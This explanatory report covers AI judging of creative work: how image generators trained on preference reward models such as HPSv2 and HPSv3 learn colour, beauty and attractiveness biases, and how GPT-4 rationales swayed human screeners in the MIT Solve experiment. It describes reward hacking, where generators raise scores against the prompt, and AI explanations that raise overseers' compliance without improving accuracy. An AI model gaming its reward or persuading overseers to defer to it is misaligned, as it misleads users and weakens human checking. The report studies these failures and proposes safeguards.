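Training the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPS alone raised its aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.66 but reduced the aesthetic score to 0.58. GPT-4o assigned these scores, so they reflect one AI model's judgment and don't show that people liked the pictures more. The smaller version of Janus-Pro gained realism even from HPS alone, probably because its images were so poor to begin with.

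### Bright colours and averaged judges

Some reward models have consistent biases in colour and light. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills a gap in a picture. The generator made 16 versions for each gap, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and the generator learned to make pictures more like the best. Training with the reward model HPSv2 led to bright, busy and vivid pictures, while training with PickScore led to dimmer, simpler and more muted ones.

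The follow-up by Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate these qualities. Images from one generator, BrushNet, scored 81 for colour after training on HPSv2 and 71 after training on PickScore. The team traced the difference to the votes used to train the two reward models. In a sample of HPSv2's training pairs, the winning images scored 4 points higher for colour than the losing ones, while in PickScore's the two were almost level. This explains well why HPSv2 rewards colourful images, but it suggests that colour has little effect on PickScore's ratings, not that PickScore rewards muted images. Without ratings of BrushNet's images before training, the comparison can't show whether training on PickScore made them more muted or left their colour unchanged.

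Whether such a bias does harm depends on the generator. Training on HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures too vibrant, but it improved the plainer pictures from FLUX.1 Fill. Shen and colleagues therefore tried averaging the rankings of nine reward models. On the larger of their two tests, GPT-4 scored BrushNet 82.7 after training on PickScore, 82.2 after training on the average and 79.9 after training on HPSv2. For FLUX.1 Fill, HPSv2 did best with 84.7, and the average scored 84.6. The average never came first, but with it the team didn't need to know in advance which reward model suited which generator.

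Averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. The example of 100 images shows how much this matters.

| Judge | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Average of nine, errors independent | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Average of nine, half of each judge's error variance shared | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Perfect judge | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If half of the error variance is shared, even a thousand judges could not raise the winner's expected quality above 2.05. Real reward models share errors, since many build on the same vision models and learn from similar votes. In the 2026 follow-up, Yuan and colleagues concluded that their average was still open to reward hacking. Adding judges doesn't always improve the result, since leaving out one weak judge raised GPT-4's score for FLUX.1 Fill from 87.6 to 89.0.

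### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

A photographer may want grain, a satirist a grotesque face, and a film-maker a room that looks miserable. In the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models score such images well when the prompt asks for them. They had a language model rewrite each of 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that people usually rate poorly, such as clashing colours, poor light or a bleak mood. Image generators made one image from each original caption and one from its rewrite, and the reward models scored both images against the rewrite.

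HPSv3 rated the image that fitted the request higher only 38% of the time. The figure was 57% for HPSv2.1, 76% for ImageReward and 85% for PickScore. It was 97% for BLIP, an older image-text matching model that wasn't trained on human preferences. ImageReward is built on BLIP, so training on preferences seems to have made it worse at judging whether an image fits a prompt.

Another AI model had decided which image fitted better, though its choices agreed well with people's. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the harsh image was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a judge that always chose the harsh image would have scored close to 100%. This makes BLIP's 97% less impressive, but HPSv3's 38% is still just as much of a failure.

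The team also tested real photographs. AI models selected 2,928 pictures from a large collection of contest and hobby photography, all with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects. The models wrote a full caption for each picture and a second caption that left out the effect. A generator made a clean image from the second caption. HPSv3 scored the photograph and the clean image against the full caption, which described the effect. The clean image scored 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15. For photographs imitating damaged or ageing film, the gap was 13.2 points.

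The comparison slightly favours the clean images because the generator worked from a description of the scene, so its image may match that description more literally than the photograph does. This advantage could hardly explain why the gap was 13 points for one effect and much smaller for others. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while polished AI images often score between 10 and 15.

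Image generators trained on automated aesthetic scores inherit the taste those scores reflect. DanceFlux is a version of the generator FLUX trained further on HPSv2.1 and a measure of how well images match their prompts. On about 64% of the prompts, the image it made when asked for something harsh fit that request no better than its ordinary image did. It could draw happy faces on request but usually failed at angry, frightened or sad ones. Flux Krea followed the harsh prompts best in the FLUX family. Its makers had trained it on their own team's taste instead of a general average.

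One reply is that most users want conventional beauty, and that blur or bad light is usually a fault. This is convincing for vague prompts. If 95% of the people who ask for "a dog in a park" want a sharp, pleasant picture, a generator that assumes so will disappoint one user in 20, and that user can ask again. But the reply doesn't justify HPSv3's scores in these tests, because the captions stated what the user wanted, which made other users' preferences irrelevant. Guo and colleagues add that Google's Nano Banana makes attractive pictures by default and harsh ones on request, so a generator can serve the minority without giving the majority worse pictures.

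HPSv3's data selection probably made the problem worse. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This removes careless votes, but it also removes most of the pairs on which people's tastes legitimately differ. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers stop measuring "aesthetics" in general and name the specific quality they are measuring, such as photorealism. An overseer could then see that a photorealism score is irrelevant to a woodcut.

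### Why the pictures start to look alike

Even a reward model that predicts people's votes perfectly can destroy variety. Most training methods include a penalty for moving too far from the original generator. With such a penalty, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) explains, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an image ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a generator asked for a lighthouse makes photographs and watercolours equally often, and that 60% of people prefer the photograph. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the photograph then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than the watercolour. If β is 1, the trained generator makes photographs 60% of the time, which matches the public's taste. If β is 0.1, it makes them 98% of the time. With no penalty at all, the watercolours disappear, although four people in ten preferred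 them.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that after ordinary preference training, image generators produced similar faces, styles, layouts and tones for varied prompts (*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*). Like the repeated phrases in AI stories, this sameness is visible only across a set of images, so a designer who asks for twenty directions for a campaign would notice it at once.

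Faces are the clearest case. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited portraits one feature at a time and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness was the feature most closely related to the score for four of five preference models, including PickScore and HPSv3. Two comparison models that weren't trained on people's preferences between images didn't show this pattern. After preference training, the faces that generators drew became younger and more female.

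The bias can also produce images that contradict the prompt. When the team adjusted images made for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" to score higher on HPSv2.1, the faces' predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 gave these images higher scores even though it is supposed to reward images that match the prompt.

In this case the reward model learned its bias from the voters. The team had 47 people rank sets of faces. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked only about image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. More votes of this kind would therefore teach a reward model the same bias more accurately. Subtracting an estimate of attractiveness from the score reduced the correlation for HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09 on one generator's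 images, but this correction works only for biases a team has already noticed.

### Penalties, reference pictures and vetoes

A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator protects variety and reduces reward hacking, but it also limits improvement. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, adding such a penalty cut the gain in PickScore from 1.12 points to 0.14. They propose instead retraining the reward model whenever the generator's images score higher on average than a set of good reference pictures, so that it learns to tell the two apart. With this method, PickScore rose by 1.08 points, and evaluators preferred the image quality to that of ordinary training 70% of the time. However, the reference pictures came from another AI generator, so the method partly replaces the reward model's aesthetic with that generator's.

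Ban and colleagues combine the predicted votes with checklists, which an AI judge uses to check whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. For strict prompts, the judge also checks that the image contains nothing unwanted. It skips that check for open prompts, such as a country road in an Impressionist style, where an added figure or some flowers may be welcome. If a detector finds a known trick, a veto cancels any credit the image got from the predicted votes. Images get no points for avoiding the tricks, so the generator can't raise its score just by passing the detectors. The trained generator beat the original in 63% of comparisons with the veto, but in only 53% when the team gave points for passing the detectors instead.

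An AI judge made those comparisons, but the final test used blind votes from visitors to Arena. The rating of the generator FLUX.2 rose from 1133 before training to 1202 after, which corresponds to the trained version beating the original about 60% of the time. Training on predicted votes alone had produced a generator that one AI judge preferred to the original 51% of the time and another preferred only 42% of the time. Training on automated scores can therefore improve a strong generator if developers guard against the method's known failures.

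All six authors list Arena as an affiliation, and Arena supplied both the training votes and the voters for the test. The result therefore shows that the generator suits people who vote on Arena. Those voters may also favour attractive faces. In a simulation by Mannering and colleagues, AI portraits beat real photographs by 124 rating points when the AI faces were much more attractive, a larger gap than the one between FLUX.2 before and after training.

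The vetoes cover two faults: garbled text that nobody requested, and photographic realism in place of a requested drawing style. Ban and colleagues found both by examining 205 failures of an earlier version. One image showed a napkin covered in meaningless letters, and another was photorealistic although the prompt had asked for the style of the Swedish children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. The reward model had been trained on about 5 million votes, but identifying these faults required a review of the pictures.

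## MIT Solve: human screeners who see an AI recommendation

Organisations that use AI to judge work often rely on a person to catch its mistakes. That person sees the AI's recommendation before making the final decision, and the recommendation may change how closely they look at the work. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment on this at MIT Solve, a programme that funds and supports start-ups working on social problems. The participants screened proposals for social innovation rather than works of art, but two of their five criteria were matters of personal judgement.

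### Forty-eight proposals, two and a half minutes each

MIT Solve received over 2,200 applications in 2024, and its first screening usually removes about half. For the experiment, the team drew 48 proposals at random from 531 entries on health equity. A proposal had to meet five criteria to pass. MIT Solve's staff considered three factual: whether the proposal had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge and used technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

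The 72 experts were MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The 156 community screeners were 113 business undergraduates and 43 students or recent graduates from a leadership programme. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a GPT-4 recommendation to pass or reject the proposal on each criterion, or the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale. Everyone had the full application and a timer set to two and a half minutes. They could also open an AI-written summary, so some AI help was available even without a recommendation. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

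GPT-4's prompts included examples of MIT Solve's decisions from the year before. For each criterion, the model estimated the percentage chance that a proposal met it, and the team counted anything below 75% as a failure. They chose that threshold so that GPT-4 would reject more than half of the 48 proposals, and it passed 20.

Screeners who saw a recommendation rejected proposals 9 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The table shows the share of proposals that screeners passed.

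| GPT-4's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Reject on subjective criteria | 76% | 56% | 45% |
| All proposals | 68% | 62% | 57% |

When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual criteria, showing screeners its rationale made no detectable difference to how often they followed the recommendation. When it rejected one on subjective criteria, screeners who saw the rationale followed the recommendation about 12 percentage points more often than those who saw only the recommendation. Three quarters of screeners would have passed these proposals without AI, but fewer than half did after reading GPT-4's reasons for rejecting them. Experts were swayed about as much as students.

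The overall rise in rejections partly reflects the 75% threshold. Recommendations to pass made screeners 10 percentage points more likely to pass a proposal, so if GPT-4 had recommended passing more proposals, screeners would probably have passed more too. Screeners without a recommendation passed 68% of proposals at a stage that usually removes half, so whether the extra rejections were bad depends on whether screeners rejected the right proposals.

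### How the conclusions changed

In 2024, Lane and colleagues recommended AI for factual criteria and human oversight for subjective ones. They reported on the quality of the screeners' choices only in a supplementary analysis. By outside judges' ratings, screeners who saw a recommendation without an explanation chose better proposals than either of the other groups.

A 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, focuses on overreliance. It reports that both groups with AI outperformed people without it, and that rationales increased compliance with the AI's recommendations without improving quality. It also mentions evidence that rationales may lead people to more often reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

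The 2026 revision no longer reports that recommendations with explanations improve decisions. It found that recommendations alone "improve decision quality, whereas narrative explanations do not" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*). Screeners who saw explanations also rejected substantially more proposals that independent experts thought should advance. There were four of these experts, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the technology consultancy Okoone.

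The 2025 and 2026 conclusions may be closer than they sound. Suppose recommendations alone raised accuracy by 5 points and recommendations with rationales raised it by 3, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Only the first gain would be statistically significant, but the 2-point difference between them could easily be due to chance. A small change in the analysis, or in the experts providing the benchmark, could then change the conclusion from "both helped" to "only one helped". In all three versions, adding rationales made screeners more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their choices. That finding is more secure than the claim that rationales cancel the benefit of the recommendation.

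The number of decisions also makes the evidence on quality look stronger than it is. About 62 people screened each proposal, so if the benchmark experts changed their minds about one proposal, the verdict on about 62 decisions would change. With only 48 proposals and one set of recommendations, the experiment provides much better evidence of how people respond to GPT-4 than of how good its advice is. Wright and Okoone both call the participants experienced evaluators, although 156 of the 228 were students or recent graduates.

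Okoone reports that rationales also reduced the number of weak proposals that got through. An organisation looking for fraud might accept that tradeoff, but it is a poor one for a first screening, where strong applicants who are wrongly rejected lose the chance of a $10,000 prize and nine months of support.

### When a rationale takes the place of checking

Lane and colleagues think this happens because screeners accept the rationale instead of checking the proposal. The rationale gives them a reason for a "reject" recommendation, which they would otherwise have to look for in the application. At 250 words a minute, reading one 200-word rationale takes about 50 seconds, a third of the time available.

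The 2024 version looked for evidence of this in mouse clicks. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds without giving reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to reject it too, perhaps because they were searching for the fault. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual grounds and gave reasons, screeners who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. These patterns fit the explanation, but the team didn't assign people to click more or less, and someone who already disagrees with a rejection may click more to find support. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) summarises stronger findings from the 2026 revision. Screeners who saw rationales engaged less with the proposals and overruled GPT-4 less often, even when overruling it would have improved the decision. The effect was strongest for borderline proposals.

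If people had complied more mainly because the rationales pointed out real weaknesses, which is a sensible reason to follow them, the rationales should have improved their choices.

The difference between factual and subjective criteria also fits this explanation. A screener can look up whether a proposal has a prototype, but has no such way to check whether it deserves a reviewer's time. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research in which people tended to accept an AI's answer when checking its explanation was as hard as doing the task themselves. The difference may also arise because screeners who saw a recommendation without a rationale already rejected 82% of the proposals that failed on factual criteria, which left less room for a rationale to have an effect.

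*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on questions with known answers. Its 320 participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People who saw a neutral explanation followed the AI more often than those who saw only its prediction, but accuracy did not detectably differ among the four groups. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

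Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, and explanations still didn't help them. Someone screening proposals rarely gets such feedback. This experiment is good independent support for the finding that explanations raise compliance without raising accuracy, but it doesn't show that explained recommendations lead to worse decisions than unexplained ones.

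SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another experiment whose conclusions were softened in revision. People caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. The first version of the paper presented explanations as a persuasion problem. The revision reports that the differences among four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and concludes that no single kind works for every task.

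Explanations can also make people more critical. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports a lending experiment in which participants were more likely to overrule an AI when its explanation showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. Those explanations disclosed what had influenced the prediction, whereas GPT-4's rationales at MIT Solve were plausible arguments for a verdict. Lane and colleagues warn that these rationales give no real insight into how the model reached its verdict.

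*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) reports an experiment on a question with no single right answer. Fifty specialists in estimating cause and effect analysed data with an AI agent and then recommended whether to expand or end a policy. At each of four steps, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent would favour. The specialists chose the favoured method 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

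Since both methods were defensible, following the agent was not overreliance in the strict sense. But the result matters for divergent criteria, because if two posters are equally good in different ways, the AI judge's leaning could decide between them while the overseer believes she followed her own taste.

### Speed and consistency

The experiment could not show whether AI speeds up screening, because everyone had the same time limit. In an interview for the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, Boussioux says AI did not speed up screening, because experts examined its suggestions closely.

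An organisation would save more time if people didn't have to read every proposal. Lane and colleagues suggest that AI could reject proposals that fail the factual criteria before anyone reads them. However, screeners without a recommendation passed 41% of the proposals that GPT-4 rejected for failing those criteria. Before automating that step, MIT Solve would need to check whether the screeners' or GPT-4's decisions were right. This should not take long for a question such as whether a prototype exists.

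People agreed with GPT-4 on 54% of proposals when they hadn't seen its recommendation, 73% when they had, and 75% when they also saw its rationale. Boussioux says AI helped non-experts reach conclusions similar to those of experts. But if people become more consistent by following the same AI, they also make the same mistakes.

Showing screeners an AI recommendation would weaken one of MIT Solve's safeguards. Normally two people screen each proposal independently and discuss it only if they disagree. Among proposals that GPT-4 rejected on subjective criteria, each person rejects 24% without a recommendation and 55% with a recommendation and rationale. If, for simplicity, each of these proposals has the same chance of rejection and the two people decide independently, both would reject about 6% without a recommendation and about 31% with one. Five times as many of these proposals would then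 be eliminated without discussion.

### Bias against new ideas

People who say they want creative ideas may still reject original ones. De Freitas and colleagues review research in which such people associated novelty with impracticality. They also review evidence that reviewers became less favourable to highly novel ideas when they had more to read. An AI judge doesn't get tired, so it might correct part of this bias, but it might also copy it. GPT-4 used past screening decisions as examples, and if the screeners who made them undervalued strange proposals, it may have done the same. If MIT Solve then used decisions that GPT-4 had influenced as examples for the following year, the bias could become entrenched.

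So far this is mostly argument. The 2025 version's evidence about unconventional proposals is the closest thing to a measurement, and it is tentative.

Familiar ideas may also become more common among the submissions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* that scientists who used AI to help write applications proposed topics closer to recently funded projects. At the US National Institutes of Health, applications with more AI writing won funding more often, though reviewers may simply have rewarded clearer writing. De Freitas and colleagues suggest having AI rewrite all submissions in one style, so that reviewers can't mistake fluent prose for a good idea. This seems sensible for business proposals but wouldn't work for a short story competition, where the writing itself is judged.

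AI can also help decide which submissions people read first. De Freitas and colleagues describe a study of 153 idea contests with more than 74,000 submissions. Ordering submissions with a model that combined AI ratings with experts' earlier ratings reduced the number people had to read to find every finalist by 28.4%, compared with ordering them by the experts' average score. Most of the reduction came from giving more weight to the experts whose ratings best matched the sponsors' preferences, and the AI ratings contributed little. Because the sponsors chose the finalists, the study shows that the method reduces reading time, but not that it is fairer to original ideas.

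### Why rare errors are expensive to catch

Overseers have less reason to look for mistakes when an AI judge makes fewer of them. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes a theoretical model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. An organisation may then find it cheaper to accept occasional failures, or even to use a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

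A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose checking one verdict takes $5 worth of effort and always reveals a mistake. The employer can't see whether the overseer checks, only whether the final decision turns out to be sound, and pays a bonus when it does. An overseer who doesn't check loses the bonus only when the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if

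0.10 × bonus ≥ $5

so the bonus must be at least $50 for every sound decision. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, it must be at least $500. Most of the money rewards decisions that would have been sound without any checking.

This argument about incentives isn't based on measurements of how screeners behave. The example leaves out the professional pride that makes many people check carefully. But it also assumes that the employer eventually finds out about mistakes. An organisation that wrongly rejects a proposal or a story may never learn what it lost, so it can't pay for vigilance in this way.

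Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that an AI judge with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee than one that fails unpredictably. If an organisation knows its AI judge is reliable on prototypes but not on originality, its screeners can concentrate on originality.

### Skills that fade without practice

An overseer who stops judging work unaided may gradually lose the ability to notice when the AI is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this worry to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when it fails. The paper reviews studies from several fields in which heavy use of automation was associated with weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance or a loss of skill. It also describes "approval fatigue", in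 which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention to them.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper is mainly about AI agents that carry out tasks, such as writing and running code. The MIT Solve experiment can't test whether their argument holds for creative work, because its sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes and loss of skill would take much longer. A fair test would follow screeners for months and regularly have them assess proposals without AI.

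The risk is probably greatest for beginners, who may never acquire the skill. A junior editor who has always seen a score before reading a manuscript has had little practice in forming her own opinion. Ransom and Lord have the same worry about deferring to critics.

### Review procedures

The simplest change is to leave out the AI's rationale, which De Freitas and colleagues recommend for screening based on the MIT Solve results. This is free, and even if the benefit proves smaller than the 2026 revision suggests, there was no sign in the experiment that rationales improved anyone's choices. An organisation that owes applicants an explanation can have the screener write it. A rationale may still be useful for factual criteria if it quotes the relevant line of the application, since the screener can check a quotation in seconds.

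Another option is to have people judge first and see the AI's verdict afterwards. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that procedures of this kind, called cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance. Several MIT Solve screeners asked for this in interviews. Nobody has tested it in the MIT Solve setting, but it has better experimental support than the other ways of presenting a verdict. It also gives screeners regular practice at judging and leaves a record of what they thought before the AI could influence them.

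Having screeners judge each proposal before they see the AI's recommendation takes longer, though perhaps not by much. Screeners who hadn't seen GPT-4's recommendation agreed with it on 54% of proposals, so they would have to look again at the other 46%. If each second look took a minute, the average time per proposal would rise from 2.5 minutes to just under 3. The organisation should also track how often screeners switch to the AI's recommendation when they disagree with it. If they nearly always switch, judging first does very little to keep their final decisions independent of the AI.

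The order in which reviewers assess the criteria also matters. De Freitas and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers who assessed feasibility before novelty selected ideas that were more innovative on average, but less varied, than those selected by reviewers who assessed novelty first. A funder hoping for one exceptional idea might prefer to have novelty assessed first, because the best idea in a varied set can be better even when the average is lower.

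Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers also suggest showing reasons for and against each proposal. This might help, because a screener who sees both sides can't simply adopt the only argument given. But no one has tested it in creative screening, and two arguments take twice as long to read. They can also make a hopeless proposal look borderline. De Freitas and colleagues suggest a variation in which AI makes the strongest case for each idea before people score it, to counteract people's tendency to overweight possible losses. That would suit a first screening, but it is also untested.

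Planting errors would help keep the overseer vigilant. The organisation shows her some wrong verdicts, records how many she catches, and corrects them all before they do any harm. If 5% of verdicts contain a planted error and she earns $100 for each one she catches, she earns an average of $5 per verdict by checking everything. In the earlier example, that just covers her effort, however rare the AI's own mistakes become. The organisation must also penalise her for overruling good verdicts, or she could earn the money by rejecting everything the AI recommends.

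It is easy to plant a factual error, such as a claim that a proposal has no prototype when the application describes one. Errors on subjective criteria are harder to plant, because the overseer may have a good reason to agree with the planted verdict. One solution is to pair old proposals that later succeeded with fabricated recommendations to reject them, provided the overseer doesn't recognise the proposals. As with the faults planted to test CritiqueCrew, the results show only how well people catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. There is no evidence yet of how much planting errors would improve creative screening.

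Auditing rejected work can reveal mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose MIT Solve rejects 1,200 of its 2,200 applications after AI-assisted screening. It picks 60 of the rejected ones at random, mixes them with some that passed, and gives them to two new reviewers who see neither the AI's recommendations nor the earlier decisions. If the reviewers think three of the 60 should have advanced, the best estimate is that 5% of the rejections, or 60 proposals, were mistakes. The sample is small, so the real number could be anywhere from about 12 to 165. At two and a half minutes per reading, the reviewers would need five hours between them to read the 60 rejected proposals.

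No experiment is needed to show that the audit can detect wrongful rejections, but how well it does so depends on its reviewers' judgement. If they share the first screeners' dislike of unusual ideas, they will approve the same mistakes. The organisation could advance a few rejected proposals at random and track their results to see what such ideas achieve. It could then train the next AI judge on those results instead of past screening decisions.
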